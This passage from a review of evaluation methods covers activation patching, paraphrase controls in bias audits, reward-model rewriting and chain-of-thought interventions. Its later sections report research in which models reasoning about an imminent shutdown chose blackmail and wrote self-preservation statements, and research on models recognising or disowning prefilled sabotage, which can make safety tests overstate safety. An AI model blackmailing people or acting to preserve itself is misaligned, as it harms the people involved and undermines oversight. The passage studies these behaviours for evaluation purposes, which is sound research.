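| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B alone | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Patch A, hold B at its original value | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Patch both | (1, 2) | 3 | 4 |

Patching one component at a time can't distinguish the rules, whatever values the researcher uses, because the extra term $a(b-a)$ is zero both when A keeps its original value and when B recomputes normally. The rules differ only when A has changed and B doesn't match it, which is the kind of combination a strict standard of naturalness would exclude.

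Kadu and colleagues calculate how much patching one component at a time misses when each component depends linearly on the others. A cubic formula in two variables has ten coefficients, and this kind of patching determines only seven independent combinations of them, leaving 30% undetermined. With five components, the undetermined share rises to 71.4%.

Real models are less extreme, because B's recomputed values scatter around the line. In all 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, any cubic difference was at least partly visible when the researchers patched one component at a time. But in 171 runs, the predicted interaction produced a mean squared difference over ten times larger when they patched both components. In 180 runs, this ratio was higher than for 95% of randomly chosen differences. The ratios show how visible such interactions would be, not whether the models contain them.

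The range of the edits also affected the comparison. At first, patching both components seemed to give weaker evidence about some possible difference than single patches did in 105 runs. But the single patches had included values beyond those the model produced on either prompt, where some cubic terms become very large. When both designs used the same range, the number of such runs fell to 9.

To look for a real interaction, Kadu and colleagues ran the two missing edits and calculated

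$$T=Y_{\text{both}}-Y_{\text{A, B held}}-Y_{\text{B}}+Y_{\text{none}}$$

where each $Y$ is the output after the edit named. If the effects of A and B simply add up, $T$ is zero. In the table it is 0 for the first rule and 2 for the second.

They applied this to GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary. B was a Name Mover head, which copies the right name to the output, and A was an S-Inhibition head, which makes Name Movers pay less attention to the repeated name. In the median run, $T$ was only 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect, although the largest value within a run was typically 17.4%. On 24 new prompts, the interaction again stayed below the limits they had set in advance. They couldn't tell whether it was larger than the interaction between unrelated heads, because most of the values for unrelated heads were too close to numerical noise.

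Testing the unnatural combinations gave a reassuring result in this case, but the single patches couldn't have provided it. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic formula to the single patches and used it to predict $T$. The median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero. Their test held the Name Mover's output fixed, so it doesn't cover the main way the S-Inhibition heads are thought to work, which is by changing what the Name Mover copies.

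## Measuring side effects with control edits

Making an edit more natural reduces its artifact, but evaluators can rarely show that the artifact is gone. Another option is to measure it, as medical researchers do with a placebo. Patients who take a sugar pill often improve too, so a trial credits the drug only with the extra improvement among patients who received it. A control edit serves the same purpose. If $E$ is the intended effect, $A$ the artifact of the edit under test and $C$ the response to the control edit, then

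$$(E+A)-C=E+(A-C)$$

The difficulty is finding a control edit with the same average side effects as the edit under test, so that $A-C$ is zero.

### Paraphrases of matched length

Yang and colleagues use paraphrases as their main control for text, because any prompt can be reworded. Rewording shouldn't change the right answer, so changes in the model's output show how sensitive the model is to wording in general.

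A model's answers change more often when more of the text is reworded. The researchers paraphrased 100 patient descriptions, changing between 5% and 60% of the tokens, and asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model about each patient. As the share of changed tokens grew, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient should visit a clinic. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavy paraphrase would therefore make the swap look harmless.

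To avoid this, they match each paraphrase to the edit it controls for:

1. Measure what fraction of the prompt's tokens the targeted edit changes.
2. Have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original prompt, changing about the same fraction.
3. Measure the result and let GPT-5.2 try again, up to 50 times, until it is within half a percentage point of the target.
4. If it never gets that close, keep the closest attempt that doesn't exceed the target.

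For example, one patient asks about arm pain after sneezing and describes themselves as "28F". Swapping the gender changes one of 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changes one, describing the ache as "fairly" intense instead of "somewhat" intense.

This worked for 98% of the gender edits. But for edits that changed over 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came close enough in size. The rest changed too little, which makes the targeted edit look more influential than it is.

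### The statistical test

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of answers that change. It misses changes in confidence that leave the answer the same, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. Yang and colleagues therefore also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the answer probabilities before and after the edit, and $M$ is their average, it is

$$\text{JSD}=\tfrac12\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k Q_k\log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

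This metric is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. In the example it is about 0.02. The other three metrics are the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is closely related to this one, and two measures of how well the answers before and after the edit agree.

For each prompt $p_i$, let $p_i'$ be the version with the targeted edit, $p_i''$ the paraphrase, and $d$ the divergence. The researchers compute

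$$\Delta_i=d(p_i,p_i')-d(p_i,p_i'')$$

and use a paired t-test to check whether the average $\Delta_i$ is higher than chance would explain. Comparing the two edits on the same prompt helps because some prompts are close calls, where almost any change can tip the answer. The flip rate gives one number for the whole dataset, so there they redraw the prompts at random many times and count how often the targeted edit's lead disappears.

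In simulations with effects of known size, the two divergences detected moderate effects that the flip rate and the agreement measures nearly always missed.

### Which effects survived

The patient's gender shouldn't affect the answer to any of the 919 medical questions. The flip rates of 14.9% for gender swaps and 14.1% for paraphrases came from an 8-billion-parameter model, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.27). For a 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04), and the Jensen–Shannon divergence gave the same result. So the larger model did respond to gender more than to rewording, but only 1.4 percentage points of its 7.4% flip rate were in excess of the paraphrase rate.

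Yang and colleagues then reanalyzed MedPerturb, a set of patient descriptions from an earlier study. That study had concluded that gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. The new analysis covered two Llama models, three yes-or-no questions about care, and four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colorful language such as exclamations. With five metrics, there were 120 tests, so the researchers required p-values below 0.05/12 to limit false positives.

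Only 5 of the 120 tests passed, all for colorful language on the smaller model. These five results may be slightly inflated, because the colorful-language edits often changed more tokens than the matched paraphrases did.

The measured effect of colorful language depended heavily on the control. Colorful language changed the smaller model's answers about managing at home 26 percentage points more often than adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" did, and the larger model's answers 10 points more often. With matched paraphrases as the control, the differences were 17 points for the smaller model and 2 for the larger. The gender edits had no significant effect under either control.

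A weaker control is to resample answers to the same prompt, since a model's answers vary between runs. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than resampling did, but in 12 of those 14 the change didn't exceed the paraphrase baseline. Some of this difference may arise because the tests used different statistics.

The researchers also checked that their method wasn't too strict to detect an effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, far more than after a paraphrase. When the researchers instead made the patient a year older and asked the same question, the models changed their answers barely more often than after a paraphrase.

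A test on professional biographies found a real but small bias. Models had to decide whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more of Qwen3-32B's answers than paraphrasing did. But the researchers also fitted a regression that recorded the direction of each change:

$$\Delta_i=\beta d_i+\varepsilon_i$$

In this formula, $\Delta_i$ is the change in the log-odds of "professor", $d_i$ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The estimate of $\beta$ was about −0.5. If the model gave "professor" a probability of 50% for a biography, a swap to female would lower it to 38%. The model's probabilities were usually much closer to 0% or 100%, so few answers changed.

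### Equal flip rates can hide a bias

Suppose a model decides whether to treat 1,000 male patients. Paraphrasing changes 70 decisions from "treat" to "don't treat" and 70 the other way. Describing the patients as women changes 140 decisions from "treat" to "don't treat" and none the other way. Both edits flip 14% of decisions, but only the gender swap changes the number of patients treated, reducing it by 140. The Jensen–Shannon and Kullback–Leibler divergences can also fail to distinguish the two edits, because they measure how far the probabilities move but not in which direction.

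A signed test can be much more sensitive than a comparison of squared shifts. Suppose paraphrasing shifts each answer's log-odds by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a gender swap has the same random effect plus a constant 0.3. The average squared shift is 1 for the paraphrase and $1+0.3^2=1.09$ for the swap. With 100 patients and normally distributed shifts, the swap's average signed shift would typically be 3 standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence of an effect. The difference in average squared shift would typically be only about 0.4 standard errors from zero.

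Yang and colleagues also reanalyzed the DiscrimEval benchmark. In its 70 scenarios, a model decides whether to recommend something for a person with a stated age, race and gender. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00. None of the 14 demographic changes had an effect that exceeded the paraphrase baseline, so the researchers call these effects statistically indistinguishable from the response to a paraphrase.

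But none of their five metrics records whether answers moved towards "yes" or "no". Paraphrases might move answers just as far but in both directions, so that the shifts average out to nearly zero. A consistent shift of 1.00 would then be a real effect. The researchers say their regression doesn't apply as directly here, because they compare each profile with a single reference profile. They could still have compared the average signed shift from each demographic change with that from the paraphrases.

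Their reanalysis of Q-Pain, a set of questions about prescribing pain medication, has a different weakness. In 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups, the early language model GPT-2 Large denied treatment at significantly different rates. In 4 of those 5, paraphrasing also had a significant effect. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt that race caused the differences. However, both groups' prompts came from the same template, with no paraphrasing. General sensitivity to wording doesn't explain why 3 of the 5 differences were higher denial rates for Asian men. A closer control would replace one name with another from the same demographic group.

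Looking only at the net change can also mislead. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, add a second attribute to existing fairness tests, for example by turning "female employee" into "older female employee". They count separately how many right answers become wrong and how many wrong answers become right. If there are 50 of each, accuracy stays the same although 100 answers changed. A neutral rewording might also cause some of those changes, so both counts need a baseline.

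### Rewriting a text twice

Reber and colleagues try to cancel the artifact rather than compare its size with the total effect. Their method, RATE, uses a language model to change the target property of a text and then change it back. RATE compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original's score. The two rewrites of their misspelled film review had the same score, so RATE correctly found that the opening letter had no effect.

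To see why this works, describe a text by three things: the target property $w$, which is 1 or 0; the features $z$ that rewriting never affects; and the features $\xi$ that it may change by accident, such as spelling. Assume that the reward is a sum,

$$R=g(w,z)+h(\xi)$$

Start with a text $y$ that has the property. The first rewrite, $y'$, removes it and the second, $y''$, restores it. If $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ are the accidental features of the two rewrites, then

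$$\begin{aligned}
R(y)-R(y')&=[g(1,z)-g(0,z)]+[h(\xi)-h(\xi')]\\
R(y'')-R(y')&=[g(1,z)-g(0,z)]+[h(\xi'')-h(\xi')]
\end{aligned}$$

In both lines, the first bracket is the intended effect and the second is the artifact. In the upper line, one set of accidental features comes from the original author and the other from the rewriting model, so they may differ systematically. In the lower line, both sets come from the rewriting model. If they follow the same distribution, $h(\xi'')$ and $h(\xi')$ are equal on average, so the artifact averages to zero. The same argument works in reverse for texts that start without the property, and RATE averages over both kinds of text.

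The proof assumes that the accidental changes follow the same distribution whichever way the model rewrites the text, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the other features.

Reber and colleagues tested this by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. As they added more typos, opening vowels appeared to lower the score more, both when they compared the original reviews and when they compared each review with a single rewrite. RATE's estimate of the effect stayed near zero. This was an easy case, because GPT-4o corrected nearly all the typos when rewriting in either direction.

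Answer length is a more realistic case. The paper prints the rewards for eight randomly chosen answers to everyday questions. Comparing each original with its first rewrite suggests that greater length raised the reward in all eight cases, by an average of 0.019. Comparing the two rewrites gives a positive effect in only five cases and an average effect of 0.002. One original was a carelessly typed answer about video games, with a reward of 0.117. The longer rewrite, which was also better written, got 0.155. When GPT-4o shortened it again, the reward fell only to 0.147, so most of the gain probably came from the better writing.

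Eight answers are too few to estimate an effect, but the full results show the same pattern. Across several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than a comparison of existing texts did, and a larger estimate of the effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' supposed preference for long answers may be mostly an artifact of how people measured it.

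### When rewriting errors don't cancel

There is some evidence that rewriting errors depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes an attribute. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model rated the quality of rewrites on a scale from 1 to 10. Rewrites that added an attribute averaged 9.38, while those that removed one averaged 7.97. A second judge's averages were 9.44 and 8.43. A low rating may mean that the rewrite failed to remove the attribute, not that it changed something else. But if removal is incomplete, the two rewrites that RATE compares are too similar, and RATE will underestimate the effect.

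Some side effects reverse along with the target property. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, point out that an answer's length can change with its clarity. If the rewriting model lengthens an answer when making it clearer and shortens it when making it less clear, the two rewrites will differ in length, and RATE will count the effect of length as an effect of clarity.

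Errors can also build up with each rewrite. Suppose the reward model scores longer texts higher, and the rewriting model always shortens a text by 10%, so 100 words become 90 and then 81. If the original has the target property, RATE compares an 81-word version with the property to a 90-word version without it, and underestimates the effect. If the original lacks the property, RATE overestimates the effect. These errors cancel if the dataset contains as many texts with the property as without it, but otherwise some error remains.

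The second assumption fails if the accidental features change how much the target property affects the score. For example, sentiment might affect a reward model's scores only when reviews are well spelled. RATE would then correctly measure the effect of sentiment on the scores of reviews corrected by GPT-4o but overestimate it for the originals.

Some texts have no clear version with the opposite property. For example, after GPT-4o changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, the question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading samples, and use only datasets in which the property makes sense for every text.

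### Asking an image editor to change nothing

An image editor can serve as its own control if the evaluator tells it to reproduce a picture unchanged. In the experiment with 500 photos, this changed fewer answers than removing an object did. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* also measures how far the model's answer probabilities moved, using the total variation distance:

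$$\text{TVD}=\tfrac12\sum_k|P_k-Q_k|$$

This is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if they have no overlap.

| When the model answers | Picture reproduced | Object removed | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before explaining | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.061 (0.042 to 0.081) |
| After written reasoning | 0.079 | 0.138 | 0.060 (0.028 to 0.092) |

Removing an object clearly moved the probabilities further than reproducing the picture did, but reproduction alone moved them 36% as far as removal when the model answered first and 57% as far when it reasoned first. The difference between the two edits was nearly the same in both conditions, so written reasoning seems to have made the answers less stable regardless of the edit. Running the model twice on the original pictures would show how much the answers vary without any edit.

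The control covered one of the study's eight models and one of its two datasets. It also can't detect damage that the editor does only when it fills a hole.

*What Generation Knows* (2026) describes a more closely matched control. It alters the original picture only in the area changed by the edit being tested, and changes the pixel values there by the same average amount, without adding, removing, moving or reshaping anything. This controls for where and how strongly the pixels change, but it still doesn't require the editor to invent a background.

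Removing an irrelevant object of similar size would serve as a control for the side effects of editing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* partly does this by using a small language model to sort the removed objects into relevant and irrelevant. The paper treats the comparison between the two groups as exploratory, and the groups may also differ in size or position.

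### Controls that change the meaning

A paraphrase is a good control only if it preserves the meaning. Yang and colleagues concede that no rewording of a medical case guarantees this, because small changes can shift the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. A doctor might take a "fairly" intense ache more seriously than a "somewhat" intense one. Such changes raise the baseline, so a real effect of gender may not exceed it.

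*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) finds that some studies of AI judges assume their edits preserve quality, some check a small sample by hand, and some check nothing. Image similarity metrics can't confirm that quality was preserved, because they measure how much an image changed, not whether it still follows its instructions. One of the studies avoids the assumption by collecting human ratings of both versions. If people's ratings change as much as the model's, the edit probably changed the quality.

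The opposite problem arises when the targeted edit creates a contradiction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier method, which changes one concept at a time, on breast cancer records, and some of the edited records made no medical sense. Suppose an evaluator changes a patient's age from 45 to 75 but leaves the word "premenopausal". The model may respond to the contradiction rather than the age. A paraphrase of the original record contains no contradiction, so subtracting its effect doesn't remove that response, and the model would then appear more sensitive to age than it is.

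Mayne and colleagues instead compare real records that differ in at most two features. Real records are usually consistent, but if two features differ, the evaluator can't tell which one changed the answer. This doesn't matter for their study, which tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its answers to similar cases. An audit of a single attribute, such as age, would do better to change the related facts too, or to add a control edit that creates a similar contradiction without changing that attribute.

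### Failing to exceed the baseline

On the 919 medical questions, the smaller model's excess flip rate was 0.8 percentage points. The p-value of 0.27 implies a 95% interval of roughly −1.8 to 3.4 points, so the data are compatible with both no excess and about 30 extra changed answers. Yang and colleagues say such results mean the effect is indistinguishable from the baseline, not necessarily absent.

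To show that an effect is negligible, evaluators have to decide how large an effect would matter and then collect enough data to rule it out. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did this for five language models that judged job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. They varied the names to suggest different races and genders, and in one task the models ranked four candidates. Before collecting the data for this test, they set the threshold at 0.067 rank positions, the largest ranking disparity in an earlier study of charitable aid.

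The first estimate of the effect of giving job applicants Black rather than white names was 0.03 positions, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.20, which was too wide to rule out a disparity of 0.067. After the researchers added 12,000 more ranked candidates, the estimate was 0.008 and they could rule out any penalty above 0.052. For borrowers and patients, the smallest effects they could detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so the lack of a significant effect in those groups is only weak evidence against a disparity of 0.067.

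They also planted disparities of known size in the patient rankings to check whether the audit could find them. The audit estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 positions at 0.48. For a planted disparity of 0.10, the estimate was 0.08, but the interval included zero. The audit could therefore detect large disparities, but not reliably detect ones as small as those in dispute.

A test can also find no effect because its design prevents one from showing. When the four candidates had identical applications and names from different racial groups, the models ranked them equally every time. The models also ranked candidates equally every time when the only difference was a hobby or neighborhood, so the equal rankings across racial groups weren't good evidence of fairness. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on candidates whose applications differed in quality, with each race appearing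 equally often at each quality level. As a placebo, they repeated this test with made-up groups whose names all suggested the same race and gender.

Control conditions can contain mistakes too. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 rating points lower. The two groups had received different sets of applications, and the gap almost disappeared when the researchers compared only the applications that both groups shared.

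### Controls inside the model

Researchers who edit activations also use controls. Nur'aini and colleagues compared ablating a circuit with ablating the same number of random heads, and Tanyel and Ayvaz used whole-activation patching as a reference for learned directions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a control network with the same design as the network under study but random weights.

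The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for running many tests found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper gives a similar example using a version of BERT with random weights. A simple classifier trained on its activations could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, even though the network had learned nothing about sentiment.

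A control network shows how much of a finding the method would produce without any learned mechanism. Makelov and colleagues applied this idea by giving an MLP block random weights, and found an even stronger direction for the order of the names. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such a test a low bar. A fully random network has no activations shaped by training, so it can't show how much damage an edit does by pushing a trained network away from its natural activations. Randomizing just one block keeps the other layers' learned weights, so it is a closer control for an edit to that block.

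## How language models respond to text inserted in their own output

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. An evaluator can test whether the answer depends on that text by changing one step, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether the answer changes. Saffarini, in *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, injected errors into the reasoning of eleven leading models. The answer stayed the same in roughly a fifth of trials, which Saffarini takes as evidence that it didn't depend on the written reasoning.

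In a related technique called prefilling, the evaluator writes the start of the model's answer, or a whole earlier turn of the conversation, and the model continues as if the text were its own. This puts the model in situations it would rarely reach by itself. For example, to test whether an AI agent would continue sabotage it had already begun, an evaluator can write the beginning of the sabotage instead of waiting for it to happen.

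Inserted text can be fluent and sensible and still be off-distribution, because this model would not have written it at this point. A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its input. In ordinary use, the model's answer so far therefore consists of tokens to which it assigned reasonably high probability, but inserted text breaks that pattern. Nothing inside an answer marks who wrote which words, yet recent experiments contradict the claim in Amii's *Unreliable narrators*, an explainer about such tests, that a model can't distinguish edited reasoning from its own.

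### Inserted and resampled sentences

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls a sentence on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it given the preceding text, and off-policy otherwise. The same sentence can be on-policy in one place and off-policy in another.

The researchers compared off-policy and on-policy sentences in scenarios about blackmail and whistleblowing. In the blackmail scenario, the model handles email for a fictional company and reads that an executive will wipe it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. The researchers added sentences to the model's reasoning that might make it less likely to use this information, such as expressions of doubt, ethical concerns or suggestions to pause. The off-policy sentences came from three sources: the researchers' own writing, other models' reasoning, and the same model's reasoning in other runs.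 For the on-policy sentences, they had the model generate many possible next sentences and picked those with the intended meaning.

The off-policy sentences had almost no effect on how often the model chose blackmail or whistleblowing. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behavior. Results were similar when the researchers chose the positions at random instead of picking the most important ones.

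Macar and colleagues think that off-policy sentences often don't fit the surrounding reasoning, so the model ignores them or soon returns to what it was doing. They also checked the text immediately after each insertion. The table shows how often the inserted sentence had no effect on that text and how often it changed the model's plan. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. The last column comes from a separate test on mathematics problems.

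| Source of sentence | Blackmail: no effect / new plan | Whistleblowing: no effect / new plan | Mathematics: no effect / new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

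In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones did, so most of the difference in final decisions can't be due to the model ignoring the handwritten sentences. More likely, the model changed its plan for a few lines and then returned to the earlier one. In mathematics, the handwritten sentences were the most likely to have an effect, perhaps because "check that step" makes sense almost anywhere in a calculation.

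The two kinds of sentence also differed in content. A typical handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while one resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responded to a far-fetched idea the model had just written. A specific objection may be more persuasive than a general one. In a further test, an AI agent chose the insertions and could see the probability the model assigned to each candidate sentence, but its choices were still less effective than resampling. This suggests that improbable wording isn't the whole problem, but it doesn't separate the effect of being on-policy from the effect of being specific.

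### The resampling procedure

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to measure how much each sentence in a model's reasoning matters. Their method resembles resample ablation, except that it takes the replacement from the same context instead of a different input.

1. Split a complete piece of reasoning into sentences, $S_1$ to $S_n$.
2. Cut it just before $S_i$ and let the model write 100 new continuations, each ending in a decision.
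3. Keep the continuations whose first sentence, $T_i$, differs in meaning from $S_i$, according to a separate model that measures similarity.
4. Compare the decisions in these continuations with the decisions when $S_i$ stays in place.
5. Check whether the removed idea comes back later. If it does, cut the text there and resample again. The number of rounds the idea survives is its resilience.
6. Repeat the comparison using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

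The comparison in step 4 is

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the decision with $S_i$ in place, $A'$ is the decision after resampling, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same.

The first four steps work like a randomised trial. Once the preceding text is fixed, only chance determines which sentence the model samples next, so a difference in later decisions must come from that sentence.

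Macar and colleagues applied all six steps to four models, using 20 examples per model of reasoning that led to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing them barely changed the decisions, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The researchers conclude that the statements about survival were probably rationalizations, although they concede that the model's internal computation may not match its text.

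The larger effect for plans is harder to interpret, because step 6 selects continuations by what the model writes later. Suppose 60 of 100 continuations end in blackmail, and 55 of those 60 state the plan, while none of the other 40 do. Of the 45 continuations without the plan, 5 end in blackmail, or 11%. Selecting those 45 lowers the rate from 60% to 11% even if writing down the plan had no influence on the decision. This kind of selection is more likely to create an effect than to hide one, so the near-zero result for self-preservation is more convincing.

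### Edits that the model follows

Other experiments have found that a single inserted sentence can have a large effect. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze described in text. They stopped its reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence claiming that the model's second-choice move was correct. When the model had given less than 70% probability to the move it would eventually make, the added sentence always switched its choice. When that probability was at least 95%, the sentence still switched the choice in 62.5% of cases. A neutral control sentence of similar form changed the choice in only 9.6%.

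When the model had to respond probably explains much of the disagreement with *Thought Branches*. Okcu and colleagues made the model choose a move immediately after the edit, while Macar and colleagues let it finish reasoning, which gave it time to return to its earlier plan. The sentence inserted in the maze also named a specific answer, unlike a general expression of doubt.

Models often recover from edits to their reasoning when they can continue writing. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit to models' reasoning about mathematics, science and logic, and the models generally still reached the right answer. Larger models recovered better. Early edits did more harm than late ones, even though they left more room for correction, so time to recover isn't the only factor. The effect also depends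 on the type of edit. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), sycophantic edits lowered small models' accuracy by 7%, and skipping steps caused a loss of 15%.

Saffarini's test is harder to interpret because models can recover from injected errors. If the answer stays the same after an error is injected, the model may never have used the reasoning, or it may have used the reasoning carefully enough to correct the error. Saffarini also requires that the model can repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked, but a model that corrected the error could do that too.

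Experiments on DeepThinkVLA, a robot-control model, give stronger evidence that written reasoning can determine what a model does. The model receives a camera image and an instruction, writes brief reasoning, then produces a series of movements. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 simulated attempts per condition across ten tasks.

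| Instruction | Reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction, then objects replaced | 76.5% |
| Objects replaced | Written from the altered instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects replaced | Written from the correct instruction, then inserted | 59.3% |

Inserting the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points in success rate, and all ten tasks improved. Corrupting the reasoning while keeping the instruction correct lowered the success rate by 20.8 points. In the recovery condition, only the inserted reasoning still contained the original goal, so the robot's movements must have depended on its content.

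This is consistent with the idea that foreign text is easy to ignore, because the correct reasoning was hardly foreign to the model, which had written it from the current image and the correct instruction. The reasoning was off-policy only when paired with the altered instruction. The model also had no opportunity to reconsider, since it produced its movements directly from the inserted text and received a new insertion every ten steps.

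The sizes of the effects are less certain than their direction. Inserting the reasoning duplicated the markers around it. Trinh and colleagues checked how this duplication affected just one movement, where the change was up to about a quarter of the largest component, and they didn't measure its effect on success. They suggest reinserting the model's own unchanged reasoning throughout a task as a control. The corrupted reasoning also often named objects that weren't in the scene, so some of the 20.8 points may come from confusion rather than from the model following the text. The researchers inspected five recorded attempts, of which two failed, and in both failures the robot went for the object named in the altered text.

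### Whether models detect prefilled text

If a model responds differently to text it didn't write, an evaluation based on prefilling may not show how the model would continue its own behavior. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured this using harmless preferences, such as whether a model would choose indie games or blockbusters. For each of eight models, they kept only questions that the model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice as reasoning, as the opening of an answer, or as a complete earlier turn.

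The researchers recorded whether the model returned to its usual choice, then told it that someone might have tampered with its earlier text and asked whether this had happened. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on the type of insertion, and none of its own unaltered text. It detected considerably more insertions when the researchers let it reason before answering or described prefilling in more detail, so the original figures are closer to a lower limit on its detection ability than to an estimate of it.

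Detecting an insertion and resisting it were largely separate. The table shows the cases in which Claude Opus 4.5 did only one of the two.

| Inserted text | Flagged it but kept the inserted choice | Returned to its usual choice but didn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of an answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

The researchers also had another model classify the continuations in which Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice. About 40% contained no sign that anything had changed. The rest usually included a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection", and about a quarter of all the continuations openly corrected the earlier text.

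A model can return to its usual choice without recognizing that the inserted text is foreign. For example, a model with a stable preference for indie games may return to it regardless of who wrote the opening. In all eight models, the direction of the inserted argument strongly affected whether the model returned to its usual choice. Having another model reword the text had little consistent effect on this, although it made the Claude models much more likely to flag the text. A tendency to return to usual choices could also explain why Macar and colleagues' inserted doubts had so little effect on the final decision, even if the models never identified the doubts as foreign.

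A second experiment by Wang and colleagues shows the consequences for safety testing most clearly. They gave models 500 synthetic records of an AI agent misbehaving and had them continue as that agent. GPT-5.2 avoided further misbehavior in about 94% of cases. When the researchers asked who had written the earlier messages, Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88% of cases. A model that drops someone else's sabotage might still continue its own, so a good score on this test could overstate how safe the model is. But the researchers had no comparable records of misbehavior by the tested models themselves, so the 88% may partly reflect a tendency to disown any bad behavior.

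Harmless records show how much such figures depend on other cues. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded. In one set of records, the testing software had left hidden tags in the messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence of tampering.

Results for somewhat newer models are mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of the programming work it was shown, including its own successful work, so its high rate of flagging wasn't evidence of accurate detection. It did better with single turns replaced in fixed conversations, rating a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When it and 13 other models only had to continue those conversations, they almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. In June 2026, Anthropic reported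 that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefilling than Sonnet 4.6, although it did better on most other measures of alignment.

### Recognition without a report

A model's answer to "did you write this?" is only one sign of recognition. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked at how uncertain a model is about its next token. They measured this with entropy,

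$$H=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero if the model is certain and rises as it spreads probability over more tokens.

G. and Lindsey had five chat models answer the same 20 questions, then had each model process all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Differences in how predictably the models write can't explain this, because the most predictable model's answers would then have had the lowest entropy for every model. Overall, they report entropy three to four times lower on a model's own text. The difference was essentially absent in the smallest models, with about 2 billion parameters, and grew with model size. It was also absent in a version of Llama 3.1 70B without chat training.

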